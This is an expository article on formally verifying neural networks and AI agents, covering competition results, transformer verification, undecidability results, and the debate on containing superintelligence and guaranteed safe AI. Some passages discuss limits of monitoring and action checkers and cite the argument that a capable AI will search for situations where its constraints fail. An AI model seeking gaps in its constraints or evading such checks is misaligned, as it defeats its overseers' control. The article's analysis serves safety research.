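Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the limit of 116 seconds each. Nine years earlier, tools could not solve some of these instances.

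The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 regular instances and had no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Here AI wrote the verifier rather than the proofs, so users have to trust that the verifier's code is correct.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A late bug caused 955 such answers from Agate, an early prototype. NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

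These counts may miss false proofs, because the organisers can refute a proof only if they know the answer or some tool finds a counterexample. ACT solved a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances but reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with the winner's 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

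### Size and difficulty

The table shows that parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGGNet16 instances. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those instances shared a six-hour time limit and some allow changes to only one of the image's 150,528 input values. The transformer instances had 100 seconds each, and their designers had removed the easy ones.

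The number of neurons the bounds leave undecided matters more than the number of weights. If a neuron is on for every allowed input, it is a linear step, however many weights feed into it. Wider input sets and looser bounds leave more neurons undecided.

Rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's total z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same value but contains two neurons that can each be on or off. ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the competition, uses a similar method to turn decided neurons into undecided ones.

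Larger networks still take more memory to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard bound propagation keeps all its matrices on one accelerator. They adapt methods for training large models to spread the matrices over several accelerators.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to have tight bounds through certified training, which includes the computed bounds in the quantity that training minimises. Researchers usually judge the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

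Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed six such networks. The best certified result was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.04%. When changes of up to 8 were allowed, a network of the same design classified 57.19% correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.49%.

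Part of the gap comes from the verifier's limits. Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. It left 6.58% of images unsettled for the first network and 14.33% for a wider version. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but if all the unsettled images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.61%, ahead of the first network's 72.62%.

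There is no theoretical reason why bounds that are quick to compute must fail. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a result that for any network there is a similar one that interval bounds can prove robust. However, constructing it probably takes exponential effort.

### What a robustness proof covers

Most of the image properties above are cases of local robustness, which means that no change below a set size to one given input alters the network's answer. Researchers use local robustness partly because they can specify it mathematically. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to specify mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network.

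Local robustness is a narrow property. A network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust. A proof for one photograph does not apply to another, and a limit of two brightness steps does not cover fog or a different camera angle. A network that gives more than one answer also cannot be robust at every input, because a tiny change to an input right next to the boundary between two answers can change its class. A global version of the property therefore has to make an exception for such inputs or measure something other than the final class.

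Broader specifications are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu properties restrict the network's advice over whole ranges of flight situations. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, covers a bounded state space for control tasks with two to six variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all twelve instances. But *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard verifiers examine the network in isolation, so a system in which the network acts repeatedly needs further proof.

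### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers round the results of their arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because numbers of that size are stored in steps of 8. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. A network's output can likewise depend on the order in which the processor adds numbers. Even if a proof shows that the correct class scores highest, the running code may choose another class when the margin is smaller than the rounding error.

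The verifier's own calculations have the same problem, since a bound rounded the wrong way may no longer be valid. A verifier can avoid this by rounding bounds outwards. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is designed to remain sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, though its developers don't make the same claim for its GPU mode.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers counted as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. If that output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge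 that borderline cases still depend on the software.

### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, which divides its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. In a step called attention, the network computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Both the scores and the weights are harder to bound than a ReLU.

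To compute a score, the network multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then (x + 1)(1 − y) cannot be negative, which gives xy ≤ x − y + 1. Similarly, xy ≤ y − x + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1, the first bound is 3 and the second is −1, the true value. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first bound is −1, again the true value, and the second is 3. The smaller bound is always the better one, but keeping both for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially through the layers.

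In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao write the smaller of A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), which lets them reuse the adjustable lines developed for ReLU networks. They tested the method on ten models that judge the sentiment of a text, including the compact language model TinyBERT, and obtained tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

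The second obstacle is softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, because raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight. Suppose a verifier knows a range for each of K scores and wants the lowest possible weighted average of K fixed values. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the minimum occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations. The average is lowest when the smallest values get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so after sorting the values, the verifier only has to try K + 1 cut-off points. For 16 tokens, this means 17 cases instead of 65,536.

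On small models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, this raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify from 20.3% to 77.8%. For all ten digits, with the same allowed change, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The softmax step is exact given the score ranges, but those ranges are loose and don't capture relationships between the scores.

The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In its text benchmarks, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small, non-transformer network that classifies the list. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that uses the zonotope approach to work towards verifying large GPT models, the kind of transformer behind many chatbots.

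## Verifying language models and AI agents

The verifiers in the competition work on inputs of a fixed size. Language models accept texts of many lengths, and a proof about texts of 20 tokens doesn't cover texts of 21. An AI agent is a model that acts in repeated steps and reads the results. A proof about an agent would also have to cover its tools, its stored notes and an environment that changes between steps.

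### Texts of any length

Many verification tasks for text classifiers reduce to the simplest one, which is checking whether a classifier accepts any text at all. Suppose a filter should accept a message only if a value comes immediately after every key. We can check this by building a second classifier that accepts a text exactly when the filter accepts it and some key has no value immediately after it. Any text that the second classifier accepts is a counterexample.

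*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of transformer encoders, models that read a whole text and return one result instead of writing a reply. The encoders in this class compute with exact numbers, have access to each token's exact position however long the text is, and use attention that averages only the highest-scoring tokens.

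The proof uses a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles can fill rows of growing length so that neighbouring tiles match. A text lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbours. Rows of tiles can record the successive contents of a computer's memory, so an algorithm that solved every such problem would also solve the halting problem. The question remains undecidable even if the encoder's precision is limited to a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the text's length.

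If the text can have at most n tokens, the problem is decidable, because there are finitely many texts to try. Its complexity depends on how n is written. In unary, where a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, the problem is NP-complete. In binary, the same limit takes only ten digits, and each further digit doubles the permitted length. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time. Both results assume that the encoder runs in polynomial time and that the class of encoders includes the idealised ones. Theorists have proved that no NEXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but they have not proved this for NP-complete problems.

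Real processors store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable even without a length limit, because the codes that mark positions must eventually repeat and attention can distinguish only finitely many cases. Sälzer and colleagues showed that the problem is in NEXPTIME for encoders with periodic position codes, and NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can use arbitrary ones. Fixed precision therefore removes the undecidability, but the worst-case complexity is still very high.

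The complexity is higher still for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each token takes information from exactly one other token. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that can be solved with exponential memory, and under standard assumptions it takes doubly exponential time. Unlike the fixed-width encoders above, these transformers can restrict attention to earlier or later tokens and pick the nearest match.

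This complexity arises because a small transformer can accept only texts that contain a very long count. For example, it can require a text to consist of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111, in which neighbouring letters obey a rule. With N-bit block numbers, the blocks can represent a memory of 2^N cells. If each cell holds one bit, the transformer can also check a series of memory contents that counts up to about 2^(2^N), which is 65,536 for N = 4 and about 1.8 × 10^19 for N = 6. The length of the shortest accepted text can therefore grow doubly exponentially with N, so a search through short texts may find none that the transformer accepts, even though it accepts a longer one.

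These worst-case results concern transformers that researchers constructed for the proofs. A model trained on ordinary text may contain no such counter, and none of the theorems shows that a particular trained model is hard to verify. The theorems also do not rule out incomplete methods, which include the existing verifiers for transformers.

### An agent's states

The model in an AI agent chooses each action based on its context, which is the text containing its instructions, its earlier output and the results from its tools. A complete state of the system must include the context, the contents of the tools and the condition of the environment. The model's weights stay fixed, so they add no states.

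A context of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible values. If the agent also keeps one kilobyte of notes, the number rises to about 10^7,466, excluding the environment. Most of these states will never occur, but search-reduction methods can skip or merge states only with justification. Partial-order reduction relies on steps that don't affect each other, whereas every token in the context can influence what the model does next. To merge two contexts, a verifier must establish that the model's behaviour in both meets the specification, and there is no simple rule for recognising such pairs.

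Single tokens lose influence in extremely long texts. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that changing one token other than the last alters the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, for n tokens and L layers. With 32 layers, however, this expression falls below 1 only at about 10^68 tokens, so the bound is not useful for real contexts.

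Qiao and colleagues also studied whether transformers and agents are Turing complete, or able to carry out any computation that a program with unlimited memory can. A single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete, even if it writes out intermediate steps. For example, each "+ 1" added to the sum 1 + 1 + 1 changes the answer, but in a long enough sum the position codes repeat and some attention weights become too small to store, so the transformer can no longer tell all the sums apart. Many earlier proofs of Turing completeness avoid this problem by using a different transformer for each maximum input length.

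An agent can overcome the limit by writing to an external memory. For every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent that performs the same computation. The agent runs in a loop and consists of fixed-precision transformers, simple tools and a memory module that must be able to grow without bound. By the halting argument, no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever take a forbidden action. If the memory has a maximum size and the environment is finite, the question is decidable.

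### Can an algorithm recognise every harmful program?

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied the halting argument to a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence can run any program on any input.
2. To contain it, people need an algorithm that decides, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm anyone.
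3. Some programs can cause harm.
4. As in the proof about mutual exclusion, we can build a program that causes harm exactly when another given program halts.
5. The algorithm in step 2 would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

Step 2 is the questionable premise. People could instead block every program that they cannot prove harmless. A sound verifier is enough for this, even if it cannot settle every case. This policy will block some harmless programs, but the theorem does not show whether those include many that people would want to run.

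Melo and colleagues (2025) reply that designers choose which programs to build and can require them to halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes them as reasoning that people can in principle check all the behaviour of a machine that always halts and has a finite domain. The check may still take too long to finish, and a program that halts can cause harm before it stops.

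Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI that modifies itself could turn into any finite configuration, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list every logical sentence that is true in all finite structures, but this theorem is relevant only if the hardware can grow without limit. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible memory contents, even if it rewrites its own program, so self-modification is one more kind of step in a finite transition system.

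Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a safety certificate can persist only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, which is too strong. A system could keep changing and remain safe if it installed a new version only when a checker accepted that version's safety proof. Gumbau Mezquita treats such schemes as a sacrifice of generality, and they do have a drawback, because the system must reject safe changes that lack a proof. He also argues that an AI able to audit a general AI must itself be general, and would therefore need its own auditor, and so on. Proof checking avoids this regress, because a small program can check proofs that it could never have found.

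### Arguments from complexity and information

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safety verification is computationally impossible for highly capable AI. One of its theorems states that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy, a mapping from inputs to outputs, that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Unless P equals NP, then, no polynomial-time algorithm can verify every policy. But this result, like the similar one for ReLU networks, concerns the worst case, and competition tools have still settled every ACAS Xu instance.

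Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI will search for the rare situations in which its constraints fail. That is a good reason to demand a proof covering every input. But the theorem's worst case is the hardest policy anyone could give the verifier, and developers can choose systems that are easier to verify, as they already do with certified training.

Another of Yao's theorems states that safe policies have measure zero, which would mean that a policy drawn at random from a continuous range is safe with probability 0. Yao supports it with an experiment on 50,000 random linear policies. In it, 186 policies (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard limit, but a set of measure zero should have produced none. The probability also may not apply to trained policies, because training doesn't pick policies at random.

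*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses an information-theoretic argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem states that, for large enough n, a fixed sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

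To see why, suppose the system could prove that K(x) > n for some string x. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about 30 bits for n = one billion. For large n, this program would be shorter than n bits, so K(x) could not exceed n.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed never exceeds 50 km/h. A program can read a log of a million irregular speeds and compare each one with the limit, and a record of this computation proves compliance however complex the log is. The proof system may be unable to prove that the log has no short description, but checking the speeds does not require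 that fact. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but if the conclusion were right, some of those proofs would not exist in the fixed system either.

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, presented a proof based on Kurt Gödel's logic as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Another, simpler reason is that a system's environment can change in ways its designers did not expect.

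### Neural networks that control a machine

Some proofs cover a neural network that acts repeatedly, but only when the network controls a system with few variables and its designers have equations that predict how each action changes those variables.

Suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step, the network's steering halves x, and wind then moves the car by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. If x is between −1 and 1, it will be between −0.6 and 0.6 after the next step. Being within one metre of the centre is therefore an invariant: checking a single step proves that a car that starts in this range stays in it for a drive of any length. For a real network, a verifier can combine the network with the equations of motion and use bound propagation to check the step for all starting positions at once.

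If a gust can move the car by 0.6 metres, the car can go from 1 to 1.1 and leave the permitted range. The network is the same, but the proof no longer applies because it relied on a wrong model of the wind.

The control tasks in the cersyve benchmark have only two to six variables. If we divide the range of each variable into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give 10^12. Each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations by 100, although a verifier can cover many of them together. When the controller works from camera images, the designers also need a model of what the camera might capture. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes the vision components of such systems as difficult to verify formally.

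### Checking each action

Engineers can leave an agent's language model unverified and instead prove properties of a small program that checks the agent's actions. This program allows a proposed action only if the action satisfies a rule.

For example, an agent that pays invoices might have a limit of €1,000 a day. The checker stores the total s that the agent has spent that day, and allows a payment p only if p is not negative and s + p ≤ 1,000. It then adds p to s. The condition s ≤ 1,000 holds at the start of the day, when s is 0, and every allowed payment preserves it. This proof allows for any output from the model, so it holds for all 10^5,000 possible contexts.

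The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through the checker. The checker must finish updating s before it checks the next request; otherwise, it could compare two simultaneous payments of €600 with the same old total and allow both. Engineers can verify these requirements with the methods already described, because they are properties of ordinary software.

A harder problem is that the rule may not capture what people care about. A €900 payment to a fraudster satisfies the limit, while an urgent, legitimate payment of €1,100 violates it. The checker can compare numbers, but it can't determine whether an invoice is genuine without reliable information about the outside world. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as a general limit of run-time monitoring.

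Participants in that workshop also agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory usually does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. Proving that an agent never causes harm would require a definition of harm precise enough for a machine to check, and a model of how each action leads to harm. According to the workshop's report, overestimating the worst case could also make a system less safe.

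### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) made these requirements explicit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of the acceptable effects. A verifier must produce a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares the proposal with the models structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Those models are useful, but the proposal goes much further by seeking strong formal guarantees. Dickson mainly objects that proofs about the physical world can cover only rough approximations of it.

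Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified. He expected AI to become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade, though he thought the transition to provably safe systems might involve great hardship. His reply answers the undecidability arguments well, since designers can avoid programs they cannot verify. It is less convincing against Dickson, because designers cannot make human bodies or societies easy to model.

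There was little research on such guarantees when Dalrymple worked on them for the British research agency ARIA. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* counted about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and 30 in 2023. In a note in the document, Dalrymple observed that the major AI companies' safety work did not aim at proof-like guarantees.

By October 2026, Claude had written proofs for 123 software libraries. This bore out part of Omohundro's expectation, since AI had made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's project could rely on precise descriptions of a processor and an operating system, both designed by people. No comparable description exists of a hospital or of how people respond to advice. The project verified the libraries' code and proved nothing about how Claude behaves.
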